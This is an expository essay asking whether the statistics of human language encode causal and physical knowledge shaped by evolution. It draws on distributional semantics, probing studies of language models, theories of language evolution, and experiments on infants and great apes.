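# Does the Statistical Structure of Human Language Encode Causal and Physical Knowledge Inherited from Evolution?

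## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text. They correctly answer many questions about causes, objects and physical events, such as whether a dropped glass will probably break or whether a rope can push a cart as well as pull it. Some of them learned from text alone. One explanation of their success is that evolution shaped how people, and to some extent other animals, make sense of events, that people built their languages on that understanding, and that the statistics of word use therefore carry it to any learner able to pick it up. This explanation draws on linguistics, developmental psychology, the study of animal minds and machine learning, and it combines several claims that need separate tests.

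Even a short sentence can carry a lot of information about the physical world. In "The glass fell and shattered", both verbs share a subject, so the reader assumes that the same object fell and shattered. "Fell" describes a downward movement that needs no one to perform it. "Shattered" describes a change that only brittle things can undergo (a towel can fall, but it cannot shatter). The past tense places both events before the moment of writing, and the order of the verbs suggests that the fall came first. "The glass shattered and fell" suggests a different scene, perhaps a windowpane that breaks and then drops out of its frame.

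None of the words encodes the causal link. Wilson and Sperber (1998), in *Pragmatics and time*, studied a close relative of this sentence, "John dropped the glass and it broke", and argued that hearers infer both the sequence and the cause from what they already know. The same knowledge supplies the interval. Hearers assume that the glass broke on impact, yet nobody who hears "They planted an acorn and it grew" supposes that the acorn sprouted on touching the soil. Order is an imperfect guide too. In "The glass broke. John dropped it", the effect comes first and readers cope without trouble, although joining the two clauses with "and" generally rules that reading out. (Blochowiak discusses an exception: "Well, John fell, and it was slippery".)

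Lascarides (1992), in *Knowledge, Causality and Temporal Representation*, compares two texts with similar syntax and the same tense. Readers conclude that the push came first in "Max fell. John pushed him", but that the turn came first in "Max turned round. John hit him", because they know what usually causes what. Readers must therefore supply much of a single sentence's causal content themselves. If text carries causal structure on its own, it must do so largely through regularities across very many sentences, such as "shattered" appearing often after "fell" or "dropped" but seldom after "folded".

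### Three claims

The *content claim* is that the statistics of text carry causal and physical structure. The *origin claim* is that this structure got into language from biologically evolved cognition. The *learnability claim* is that a learner given only text can recover the structure. The origin and learnability claims can be true only if the content claim is true, but the content claim can be true without either of them.

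Chemists worked out in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Textbooks have recorded this causal knowledge ever since, but no one evolved an intuition for stratospheric chemistry. Similarly, an automatic weather station's log might show falling pressure followed by rain year after year, and a statistician could find that pattern although no evolved understanding of weather put it there. Regularities in the world can appear in any reasonably faithful record, so the world itself is the main alternative to evolution as a source of the structure in text.

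Egyptian hieroglyphs show how content and origin could hold while learnability fails. The people who carved them had ordinary human minds and recorded wars, harvests and offerings. For well over a thousand years nobody could read them, and scholars deciphered them only after the discovery of the Rosetta Stone, which has the same decree in Greek. The inscriptions contained the structure, but those learners could not recover it from the text they had, though a stronger learner with more text might have.

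The learnability claim has a weak and a demanding reading. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) separates two positions that linguists have taken on grammar. The first is that no amount of exposure to language would be enough to learn syntax without built-in grammatical knowledge. The second is that the language children actually hear is not enough. Fluent language models are strong evidence against the first position but much weaker evidence against the second, because most models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. The same distinction applies to causal knowledge, which a learner might be able to recover from unlimited text but not from the text people have actually written.

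Some critics think the whole enterprise fails at the outset. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them. A model trained on text is given only the expressions, so on this view it cannot learn the relation. Millière and Buckner reply in part by dividing semantic competence in two. Inferential competence is the ability to relate words to each other, as in drawing conclusions and giving definitions, and referential competence is the ability to relate words to things, as in recognising a chair as a chair. The learnability claim requires mainly inferential competence. A learner could recover the fact that falls break glasses, and use it to predict what happens next in a story, without being able to point to a glass on a table. Bender and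 Koller's argument therefore concerns whether such a learner understands the story, which is a separate question from whether it can learn the fact.

### Counting the company that words keep

The idea that word statistics carry information about meaning is older than neural language models. In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed what is now called the *distributional hypothesis*, that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. Firth's slogan was "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, illustrates the hypothesis with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is sautéed with garlic, is served over rice and has leaves, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green like spinach or chard without having seen the vegetable.

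To measure this, researchers count *co-occurrence*, which is when two words appear within the same short window of text, such as four words to either side. The counts can show two kinds of association. Some words are direct neighbours, as "wrote" is of "book" and "poem". Others, such as "wrote" and "said", may seldom appear side by side but have similar neighbours. The distributional hypothesis concerns this second kind, whereas a link between a cause and its effect ("fell", "shattered") is more likely to show up as direct co-occurrence. The width of the window also affects the result. Jurafsky and Martin cite a study in which the words most similar to "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools when the window was two words on each side, and "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" when it was five.

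Raw counts mislead, because common words appear near everything. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words co-occur with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Suppose that a collection of text contains 1,000,000 windows, that "glass" appears in 1,000 of them, "shatter" in 500, and both together in 50. Then P(glass) is 0.001 and P(shatter) is 0.0005. If the words were independent, they would appear together in a fraction 0.0000005 of the windows, or half a window. They appear together in 50, which is 100 times as many as chance predicts, so their PMI is log₂ 100, or about 6.6. A PMI of zero would mean that the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles the ratio.

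The correction can reverse the ranking given by raw counts. In a small table of Wikipedia counts from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2024), "information" and "data" co-occur 3,982 times, and "cherry" and "pie" only 442 times. But the first pair has a PMI of about 0.09 and the second 4.38, because "information" and "data" are both frequent in the table anyway. PMI is also biased towards rare words. If a misspelling occurs only once in the million windows above, and that once is beside "glass", its PMI with "glass" is almost 10, higher than that of "shatter".

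A more basic limit for causal questions is that PMI is symmetric, so swapping a and b in the formula does not change the value. A score of 6.6 for "glass" and "shatter" shows that the words occur together more often than chance would predict, but not how they are related. A PMI score for "fall" and "break", or "rain" and "flood", therefore cannot by itself show which is the cause. Counting ordered pairs would record which word comes first, but writers sometimes put effects before causes, as in the example of John and his glass. Observation alone also often cannot settle causal direction.

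A *static word embedding* compresses such counts into one fixed list of numbers per word, usually between 50 and 1,000. Word2vec, a widely used program from 2013, starts with random numbers and runs through a body of text. Each time it finds "apricot" next to "jam", it makes their numbers more alike and moves "apricot" away from a few words drawn at random. Jurafsky and Martin note that the result is mathematically close to a compressed table of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero, although the program never builds a table of counts. Words with similar neighbours end up with similar lists. Relations between words can also appear as directions. If the step from "apple" to "tree" is applied to "grape", the nearest word is "vine". A full table of associations can thus hold relational structure that no single PMI score does. But each word has the same list in every sentence, so "glass"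 the material and "glass" the tumbler share one list. Averaging the lists in a sentence also discards the word order that distinguished the falling tumbler from the breaking windowpane.

### Inside a language model

A *language model*, in the current sense, is a neural network that takes word order into account and is trained to predict text, usually the next *token*. A token is a word or a piece of a word; GPT-4's software splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Given "The cat is on the", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares these probabilities with the actual next token, adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions of steps.

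Millière and Buckner report an argument by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas that training on text could teach a network more than word patterns, because text is evidence about whatever produced it. Someone who has to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 does better to represent it as the primes than to memorise it. Likewise, a network that must continue thousands of passages about dropped, thrown and stacked objects may do better if it represents something like weight and support. The argument makes such representations plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether training produces them, since a patchwork of shortcuts might predict nearly as well.

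The cleanest experiments use a *text-only model*, which is trained without images, sound, video or robot data. Many commercial systems do not qualify. For example, a version of GPT-4 accepted images as early as 2023. Developers also commonly train their chat models further on human rankings of answers, which adds a signal that next-token prediction does not supply.

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property from embeddings or activations, such as whether the glass in a story is whole or broken. If the probe succeeds on stories outside its training data, the activations contain that information in an accessible form.

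Probes are the usual evidence for a *world model*: an internal representation of how things are arranged and how they change, which can be used to predict or plan. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a stricter definition of part of this. Let W be the world, and let α be the process that turns it into input, here a writer who describes an event. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. Let φ be a simple description of the world, such as "whole" or "broken". The network contains a world model if some simple function g, the probe, recovers that description from the activations:

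φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

In words, describing the event directly gives the same answer as having a writer report it, running the report through the network and probing the result. Li and colleagues add tests to exclude trivial cases. The model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could recover the description directly from the input, and as *emergent* only if none could recover it from the output. It is *causal* if it makes a predictable difference to what the network produces. Their example is a 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The network produced favourable text when the researchers fixed that unit at one and unfavourable text when they fixed it at zero.

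Their definition covers the state of the world but not the effects of actions, so a network could satisfy it without being able to predict what would happen if someone dropped the glass. Li and colleagues also point out that plain co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of some aspects of the world. This complicates the test for "learned", because a successful probe may reveal only what was in the data. That possibility weakens the case for crediting the network with a discovery, but it supports the content claim.

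### What would count for and against each claim

Positive results from very simple methods support the content claim most strongly. If counts or static embeddings predict physical facts about words that were not in a probe's training data, the method itself can have contributed little to the answer. Controls are essential because activations and embeddings have so many dimensions that a linear probe can find a match by chance. One check is to repeat the probe on randomly transformed inputs. The claim is weaker if the apparent structure reflects only topic (glass and shattering appear in the same articles, with no trace of which does what to which), or if writers' habit of leaving out the obvious distorts the record too much to correct.

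Evidence for an evolutionary origin has to come partly from outside text. Infants and other animals would need to show the relevant understanding without language, and unrelated languages would need to build it into their grammars. Even then, it would be hard to tell whether text reflects evolved minds or just records the world faithfully, as a weather station does, because the two agree wherever the minds are accurate. The most informative cases are therefore those where human thinking differs from physics. When two billiard balls collide, each pushes the other with equal force, yet people write that the white ball hit the red one. If text statistics follow such human asymmetries, the world alone does not explain them, though culture still might. Wide variation between languages, or structure traceable to schooling and science, would weaken the case for an evolutionary origin.

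Showing learnability requires a text-only model that handles new situations, including questions about what would follow if someone changed something, and whose predictions shift in the right way when researchers alter the relevant activations. Correct answers to familiar questions prove little because, as Li and colleagues note, a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. Failures under slight rewording would be evidence against the model tested, and perhaps evidence that it had too little text. Refuting learnability in principle would require a proof that two worlds with different causal structures would produce exactly the same text.

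## How evolved knowledge could reach written text

Writing is only about five thousand years old, so natural selection has had little time to adapt people to it. If text carries evolved knowledge of the physical world, that knowledge must have come through the writers' minds. Benzon's essay *World, mind, and learnability*, prompted by the 2020 language model GPT-3, outlines nearly all of this path. A world without learnable regularities would contain no animals. Animals, including humans, have senses and muscles suited to the regularities around them. Human texts indirectly reflect those regularities, and a program that learns the statistics of text can recover part of them.

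The argument is that selection shapes perception and action, which shape how people divide events into things, actions, agents and results. Languages adapt to minds that work this way. Speakers' choices of words and constructions then leave statistical traces in text, which a learner picks up. Any step of this argument could fail while the others hold.

### From selection to word statistics

Natural selection can build in knowledge only of things that stay the same for long enough, as much of the physical world does. *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution* (Chater and Christiansen, 2010) gives the examples of the statistics of visual images, the geometry of a moving scene and the way the parts of an object hold together, which have been stable for tens or hundreds of millions of years. Many mammals see and move competently within hours of birth, which leaves little time for learning.

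Inherited knowledge, however, fits the places where a species' ancestors lived, not physics in general. *Language as shaped by the brain* (Christiansen and Chater, 2008) gives the example of a stick in water. People misjudge its length because human vision does not correct for refraction, whereas the vision of the archerfish, which shoots down flies with a jet of water from below the surface, does.

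An animal may also inherit a way of learning instead of a fact. Young indigo buntings migrate by the stars even without older birds to follow. In an experiment that Christiansen and Chater describe, Stephen Emlen raised fledglings in a planetarium whose sky turned around the star Betelgeuse, and the birds treated Betelgeuse as north. Their genes evidently supply the rule that north is where the sky stands still, rather than a star map, and each bird learns which stars are there by watching the sky.

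The argument about text requires that people inherit some knowledge of objects and causes, which good eyesight does not guarantee. Chater and Christiansen sort human abilities into mainly innate and mainly learned, and they list "core naïve physics" as "perhaps" mainly innate.

Seeing a hand close on a cup is also different from thinking that someone took the cup. In *Syntactic Structures as Descriptions of Sensorimotor Processes*, Knott proposes an unusually direct connection between perception and grammar. Knott compares the processes by which an observer apprehends an agent grasping an object with the underlying structure that Noam Chomsky's theory of grammar assigns to the sentence reporting it, and hypothesizes that the structure describes those processes in detail. Many linguists reject Chomsky's theory, but the broader idea does not depend on it, and Peter Gärdenfors and Brent Strickland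 have each defended other versions. All three assume that people think and talk using the same categories they use to perceive and act. If children instead learn categories such as "agent" and "result" from the language they hear, which is possible, finding those categories in text would reveal little about evolution.

Chomsky explained the fit between languages and minds by proposing a universal grammar, a set of inborn principles specific to language. Christiansen and Chater argue that such principles could not have evolved through genes adapting to language, because languages change too fast. Danish and Hindi diverged from a common ancestor in less than 7,000 years, whereas archaic *Homo sapiens* took roughly 100,000 to 200,000 years to become anatomically modern. A gene that helped its bearers learn one convention would become a handicap once the convention changed. And if genes had adapted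 to local languages, children should learn their ancestors' languages more easily than others, but they do not appear to.

With Florencia Reali, the two authors tested this reasoning in simulations. A population of 100 learners had to acquire a language of 20 yes-or-no conventions. Each learner had one gene per convention, which biased its guesses towards yes, towards no, or not at all. The more successful half of the population reproduced. While the language stayed fixed, genes with the correct bias took over, so later generations started life with much of what earlier ones had to learn, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. When the language changed, selection favoured the neutral genes, to some degree even if the language changed no faster than the genes mutated. The researchers also let the genes influence the language. When the language changed ten times as fast as the genes, the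 Baldwin effect returned only if this influence was very strong, at around 50 per cent.

The argument applies only to arbitrary conventions like the simulated ones. It doesn't rule out genes encoding expectations about solid objects, which behave the same way everywhere. Christiansen and Chater conclude that language mostly adapted to the brain, rather than the reverse. Each generation tends to keep the words and constructions that it finds useful and easy to learn, and to drop the others. The origin claim requires this influence of brains on language.

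Even a weak preference can have large effects if it acts for long enough. Suppose that in each generation 1 in 100 languages with form A switches to form B, while 1 in 1,000 languages with form B switches to A. Whatever the starting mix, about 91 per cent of languages will eventually have form B, and a few will always be switching back. Christiansen and Chater likewise regard language universals as statistical tendencies with exceptions. (Real history can be stickier than this, since some changes seldom reverse.)

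It is much less clear how much physical knowledge enters language this way. Christiansen and Chater list four kinds of pressure on language: the structure of thought, the machinery of perception and movement, limits on learning and processing, and the demands of communication. Many of the resulting patterns have nothing to do with causes or objects. English writers, for example, tend to put long phrases last, as in "She found under the stairs the umbrella that her aunt had left behind in March", while Japanese speakers prefer to put them first. Both habits reduce the load on memory, so a language model that learns either one picks up an effect of how the human brain works, but no knowledge of physics. Physical knowledge would enter through the structure of thought, but for that pressure Christiansen and Chater mostly cite proposals from philosophy and linguistics, whereas for processing they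 cite experiments.

Speakers must also put enough of their understanding into words for it to show up in the statistics of text. Benzon argues that they do, because the order and spacing of words depend on relations among the things those words mean. But speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in, and basic physics is the knowledge they can most safely omit. For example, someone who says they dropped a glass may not add that it broke when it landed, because listeners will assume it did.

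Recovering traces of evolved knowledge from text takes a suitable learner as well as enough text. In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro (2026) point out that neural networks do not start as blank slates. Engineers choose how to split text into tokens, how many layers to use and how the network relates one token to another. These choices, which the linguists call a "digital genome", limit what the network can learn.

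### Two rival routes

Causal structure could also reach text without help from evolved concepts. Events have causal structure, and speakers may simply report them. Someone who describes a hundred floods accurately enough will mention rain in many of the accounts, whatever concept of cause that person was born with.

Alternatively, people may have worked out the concepts within historical time and passed them on in words. "Vaccine", "inflation" and "short circuit" each combine a lot of causal knowledge that no infant has. A child who learns to use such words correctly benefits from other people's discoveries, and a language model may too.

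The three routes lead to different expectations:

| | Evolved minds | Reports of the world | Accumulated culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across languages | Strong shared tendencies, with exceptions | Agreement wherever speakers live under the same conditions | Differences that follow each society's history |
| Infants and apes | Similar understanding without language | No particular expectation | Little or no such understanding |
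| Errors about physics | The same errors everywhere, repeated in text | Few errors, with no common pattern | Errors that differ between traditions and shrink with schooling |
| New domains | Weak structure, or structure borrowed from older domains | Structure as good as the observations | Structure that appears once a community has developed the concepts |

None of these tests is decisive alone. Languages could describe falling in similar ways because speakers everywhere see things fall, and people could also learn the same error from the same experience. Everyone grows up with friction, and anyone might conclude from it that moving things stop unless something keeps pushing them. Evidence from very young infants helps because they have had less time to draw such conclusions.

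Shared errors can survive in text because speakers benefit from matching each other as well as from being accurate. Chater and Christiansen distinguish learning about nature from learning to coordinate with other people. A child learning to catch a ball succeeds or fails regardless of what anyone else believes, but a child learning whether a nod means yes (in Greece it means no) only has to match everyone else. They illustrate the difference with the sequence 1, 2, 3. If a natural process produced it, the next number could be almost anything, but if the task is to continue it as other people would, the answer is obviously 4. Shared biases make coordination easy, but they are often "an unreliable guide" to nature.

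Training a language model is a coordination problem in this sense, because the model is scored on how well it matches what people wrote, true or not. If most writers share a mistaken belief about how things fall, learning the mistake will improve the model's predictions. Physics textbooks in the training data will counteract this, so inherited errors should be easier to find in ordinary descriptions of events than in explicit statements about physics.

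### Language as a collective model

*How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2026) defends a largely cultural account. It describes vocabulary as a store of "prediscovered abstractions" that are much easier to learn than to reinvent. Very few people could have invented number words, yet children readily learn them with the rest of their language. People who lack number words struggle with exact quantities even when everyone around them counts. On this account, a powerful enough network that learns to predict text also learns a compressed model of what produced it, "the world through human eyes", including its causal links.

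That phrase is consistent with a role for evolution, and so is the term *umwelt*, which biologists use for the world as a particular species perceives it. But most of the paper's evidence concerns how language influences thought. Deaf children who grow up without a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe. Experiments also show that people learn a category more easily if it has a name. If words affect concepts this strongly, adults may agree about events partly because of the languages they learned, which is another reason to study infants and apes.

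Lupyan and colleagues report that the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, however, conclude that language is for communication, not for thought, because the brain network that responds to sentences does not respond when people work with numbers, interpret actions or reason about other minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that language can help build an ability that later runs separately from it in the adult brain. The two sides may be closer on physical events than on numbers. Lupyan and colleagues expect networks with no language training to manage the kinds of intelligence that other animals have, but to struggle with analogy and with other people's beliefs. Other animals probably also know that unsupported things fall, so the cultural account explains knowledge of numbers better than knowledge of falling.

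Tadahiro Taniguchi, who works on artificial agents that develop shared symbols, proposes in *Beyond Individuals* (2025) that people collectively put into language the structure that neural networks extract from it. Each person sees only part of the world, and language combines what different people see. Taniguchi calls this hypothesis collective predictive coding, after the theory that brains learn by predicting their own sensory input.

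One proposed mechanism is a naming game between two agents that look at the same object from different positions. The speaker proposes a name, and the listener adopts it if it fits the listener's own view better than the current name does. If the new name fits only half as well, the listener adopts it half the time. The agents then swap roles and repeat the process. In the long run, they use each name about as often as a single observer with both views would judge it correct, although neither agent sees the other's view. This procedure is Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard statistical method, divided between two agents.

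If human language works roughly like this, a model that learns the distribution of text also learns what Taniguchi calls a "collective world model". The proposal explains how scattered observations could end up in shared words. It does not require the observers to have evolved, and researchers have run naming games between artificial neural networks. The mechanism would therefore suit the reporting route as well as the evolutionary one.

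### Comparing training with evolution

Other writers compare evolution with the training process itself. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) responds to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), who wants machines to learn from experience as animals do. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, objects that animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes because evolution has set up its brain in advance. It could never learn this by twitching its muscles at random. Karpathy calls pretraining, the long first stage in which a network learns to predict text, "our crappy evolution", because engineers cannot rerun evolution but do have a great many documents to train on.

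Soon afterwards, in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel raised the difficulty that evolution has to pass everything through about three gigabytes of DNA, which cannot specify every connection in a brain. Benzon gives the brain 86 billion neurons with some 10,000 connections each, so three gigabytes comes to one bit for roughly every 36,000 connections. Patel suggested that evolution therefore supplies a method for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies knowledge. Karpathy largely accepted the point, but replied that pretraining does both, since the network stores facts and also develops general procedures for continuing patterns. Karpathy added that the facts may even hold the network back. In Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of the AI company Anthropic placed pretraining somewhere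 between evolution and individual learning. Models start from random numbers, while people start with expectations from evolution.

Patel's point about DNA also limits how much knowledge the origin claim can plausibly cover. Evolution could have stored some general expectations and ways of learning, like the bunting's rule about the sky, but it cannot have stored a catalogue of what breaks, floats or burns. Most of the particular causal facts in text should therefore come from what people learned through experience and culture, even if writers inherit the way they sort events into agents, actions and results.

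Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro take the comparison furthest. In their account, the settings of a network's parameters are the variants, human text is the environment, and prediction error selects among the variants. They want to show that the success of language models does not refute Chomsky. If training is a kind of evolution, it reveals little about how children acquire grammar, and models may have converged on human-like grammar much as unrelated animals separately evolved wings. They propose two tests. A model should correctly judge constructions so rare that they almost never occur in text, and it should quickly learn a new human language but have trouble with an invented one that breaks universal rules.

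The analogy between evolution and training is imperfect. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas each training step follows a calculation of which changes will reduce the error, and training usually adjusts a single network rather than a population. More importantly for the claim that the knowledge came from evolution, a network would adapt to the structure of text in the same way whether that structure came from evolution, culture or observation. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also suspect that a network will learn meaning less well than grammar, because its whole environment is text and it has no senses or body.

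### Order from within language

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz doubts that the order in text represents anything outside it. Barenholtz (2026), in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, imagines clay tablets in a lost script and an algorithm that predicts the right-hand side of each tablet from the left, although nobody knows what the symbols mean. Barenholtz argues that language models have shown ordinary language to be predictable in the same way. On this view, an embedding records only that "red" belongs near "orange", "blood", "firetruck", "angry" and "stop". Barenholtz writes, "There is no content at the address." In a conversation published by Thoughtforms Life, Barenholtz adds that continuing a text requires only the statistical structure of language, not a world model.

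Even if Barenholtz is right that a predictor needs only the order of the words, the world may still have shaped that order. Barenholtz's own experiments recover places and dates from word counts, so some of the order at least matches facts about the world. The neighbours of "red" suggest where such matches come from. "Blood" is among them because blood is red. "Firetruck" and "stop" are there because many societies paint fire engines and stop signs red, a convention they could have settled differently. "Orange" is there at least partly because evolved human eyes and brains make the two colours look alike.

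## Evidence from apes, infants and the grammars of the world

Researchers cannot examine a concept of cause the way biologists examine an eye to learn why two colours look alike, so they have looked for signs of one in other primates, young infants and unrelated grammars. Their results are much stronger evidence for an old, shared way of noticing who acts on whom than for inherited knowledge of physics.

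### Events as forces and results

*Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure* (Gärdenfors, 2021) sets out in detail how causal thinking could have shaped grammar. In this account, people understand causes as forces and represent an event with two vectors, which are quantities with a size and a direction. The *force vector* represents what drives the event, and the *result vector* represents the change that follows. When Oscar pushes a table, the force vector is the push and the result vector is the table's change of position. When Victoria boils carrots, the result vector is their change from hard to soft. An event also has an *agent*, which exerts the force, and a *patient*, which undergoes the change. It may include an instrument, a recipient or a place.

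Simpler events are special cases. If the result vector has zero length, nothing changes and the event is a state. If Victoria is walking, she is both agent and patient, because she moves herself. Rain has no agent.

Forces can also combine. A tailwind helps a boat reach the buoy it is steering for, a strong headwind prevents it from arriving, and a gale may cause a boat heading elsewhere to end up there. Phillip Wolff found that people choose between "cause", "enable" and "prevent" by comparing forces in much this way. Adults can also estimate where a motor and the wind together will take a boat. Children aged three to five can predict what one force will do to a ball, but they account for a second force only if it pushes in the same direction, so at least some of this skill develops slowly.

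Philosophers usually treat causation as a relation between two events, such as the push and the table's movement. Gärdenfors places it inside one event, and uses that event to explain the sentence. A declarative sentence expresses a partial view of an event, with at least one vector and at least one participant. Verbs express vectors and nouns express participants, which is why a sentence typically needs both a verb phrase and a noun phrase. There are four minimal combinations:

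| | Force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Oscar scrubs | Oscar cleans |
| Patient | The table is scrubbed | The table is cleaned |

"Scrub" describes what Oscar does, whether or not the dirt comes off, while "clean" describes the outcome but not how he achieved it. Other word classes supply what the verb leaves out. For example, "to the river" specifies a result vector, as a verb might, and "in front of the house" gives a location.

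This fit between events and sentences is weaker evidence than it looks, because linguists identified agents, patients and the difference between "scrub" and "clean" largely by studying sentences. A model of events that borrows these categories will naturally match sentences. A better test is whether minds without language also divide participants into agents and patients, since this asymmetry is not present in the physics, as the billiard ball example showed.

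### What apes make of physical causes

Gärdenfors argues that other animals understand only actions as causes, whether their own or another animal's. People can also reason about forces such as gravity and about causes they have not seen. Some of the evidence comes from Wolfgang Köhler's experiments, published in 1917, in which chimpanzees had to stack boxes to reach a hanging banana. Sultan, the most capable of them, held the second box beside the first and then in the air diagonally above it, and Köhler concluded that chimpanzees had "practically no statics". Vervet monkeys give alarm calls when they see a predator, but they do not react to a snake's trail or to an antelope carcass in a tree, which is a sign that a leopard is nearby.

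Civelek, Call and Seed ran a more controlled test. They dropped a reward through an opaque forked tube into one of two cups, and a sound indicated which cup it was in. The landing reward could have made the sound only if the sound came after the drop. Four-year-old children did better when it came after, so they seem to have understood the unseen cause. Chimpanzees performed at chance with either order, but so did three-year-olds, who grow up to reason competently about causes. Failing this test therefore does not show that a species lacks the concept, and the improvement between three and four may be partly due to experience or language.

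Other findings fit the proposed divide less well. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas followed a trail of leaking yoghurt to a hidden cup, although Gärdenfors notes that they ignored the trail when it did not match the missing food. In a comparison of nut-cracking, people used stone hammers on many species of nut, while the chimpanzees used them only on Panda nuts and opened hard Irvingia nuts with their teeth. But chimpanzees elsewhere crack other species with stones, which suggests that local habit may matter as much as understanding.

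Gärdenfors proposes that the ability to think about forces at a distance evolved because it helped people use tools, especially weapons. Someone who thrusts a spear feels the force, but someone who throws one has to work out its effect from how the animal behaves, and a hunter with poisoned arrows may have to wait a long time for the poison to work, out of sight of the animal. This explanation is plausible, and it places the change after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. If only humans reason about forces, comparisons with apes cannot show whether humans inherit this ability or learn it from one another.

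### What infants expect

Psychologists use the term *core knowledge* for an early, non-verbal understanding of objects, agents, number and space. On one view, core knowledge biases how languages change, so that grammars around the world keep acquiring distinctions that infants already make. This would explain some widespread features of grammar without assuming any inborn rules specific to language.

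One such distinction is between things and stuff. English speakers can say "two chairs", but they need a unit for sand, as in "two piles of sand". In 2002, Gavin Huntley-Fenner, Susan Carey and Andrea Solimando reported that eight-month-olds make a similar distinction. The babies saw either solid objects shaped like piles of sand go behind a screen or someone pour real sand there. When the screen was removed to show one item where there should have been two, babies looked longer if the items were solid objects but not if they were sand, so they apparently kept count of only the objects.

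Many languages also have special ways of expressing causation, as English does when it turns "The vase broke" into "Sue broke the vase". In Albert Michotte's experiments from the 1940s, one shape slides up to another and stops, and the second immediately moves off. Adults see the first shape launch the second, but the impression disappears if the second shape starts moving half a second later. Leslie and Keeble found that six-month-olds react differently to the immediate and delayed versions.

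That result might mean only that babies notice delays. *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (Meewis, Barezzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a stricter test. Experimenters showed babies a non-causal film until they lost interest, then switched to a different non-causal film, for example from one with a delay to one in which the shapes never touch. Babies of four and five months noticed the change. Six-month-olds did not regain interest, as if they saw both films as the same kind of event, one that is not a launch. With real toys instead of shapes, this category appeared only at ten months. Newborns already look longer at a continuous launch than at a delayed one, so babies seem to be sensitive to the components of a launch from birth and to form the category later. Either maturation or half a year of watching objects collide could explain this development.

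Infants have begun to link language and thought by three months (Waxman, 2024, *Developmental origin of a language–cognition interface in infants*). This makes very young infants a less pure test than apes, although it is hard to see how the link could teach them that sand is uncountable or that one shape launched another, since they know almost no words.

### Who acts on whom

Apes have done better with agents and patients than with physical forces. In *Humans and great apes visually track event roles in similar ways*, Wilson, Sauppe and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of human adults, six-month-old babies, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. The viewers watched 84 short silent clips of people and apes grooming, playing, eating, helping each other and handling objects. Knowing who was the agent helped to predict where viewers looked, beyond what the size and movement of each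 figure would predict. Adults and apes switched their gaze between agent and patient as the action unfolded, much as people do when they prepare to describe a picture.

Apes looked at the background more than adults did, and the babies looked mostly at the background. Wilson and colleagues take this to mean that the ability is older than language but needs time and experience to develop. The clips were also more complicated than those in most infant studies, so the babies may not have followed them. The apes' gaze shows that they treated the two participants differently, but not that they thought of one as causing a change in the other.

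In a companion study, *A universal preference for animate agents in hominids*, Brocard, Wilson and colleagues (2024) tested four chimpanzees, four gorillas, five orangutans, 50 children and 20 adults. Each watched a clip that ended in a frozen frame, then had to touch one of the two participants shown in it, with no reward for either choice.

| Who acted on what | Clips | What participants chose |
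|---|---|---|
| A living agent on an object | 25 | All groups preferred the agent |
| A living agent on another of its kind | 74 | Only human adults and orangutans clearly preferred the agent |
| An object on a person | 15 | Children and chimpanzees preferred the object; the preference was much weaker in the others |
| An object on an object | 41 | No group preferred the agent, and gorillas leaned towards the patient |

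The clips of objects hitting people are the most useful, because viewers who merely preferred living things would have chosen the person, and no group did. The preference therefore depends partly on role. But it disappeared when one object struck another, the case that matters most for physics. Human adults showed no preference there either, although they can easily say which ball hit which, so the lack of a preference does not show that apes fail to see the difference.

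Brocard, Voinov and colleagues (2025), in *Spontaneous Encoding of Event Roles in Hominids*, tested whether apes register agent and patient roles without being asked. Participants saw photographs of two animals or people interacting, one tinted blue and the other green, and had to touch the one with their assigned colour. Roles were irrelevant to the task, but responses were about 10 milliseconds slower when the target's role changed from one photograph to the next.

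The method is interesting, but the result for apes rests on one chimpanzee, Kume, the only one of ten apes to finish the training. Kume touched the correct animal 66 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99 per cent for the students, and the researchers had to exclude 54 per cent of his trials. With photographs that showed only chimpanzees, he was much faster when the role changed and the target stayed on the same side, the opposite of the predicted effect. The experiment also had no control with the two figures back to back, so posture could account for some of the slowing.

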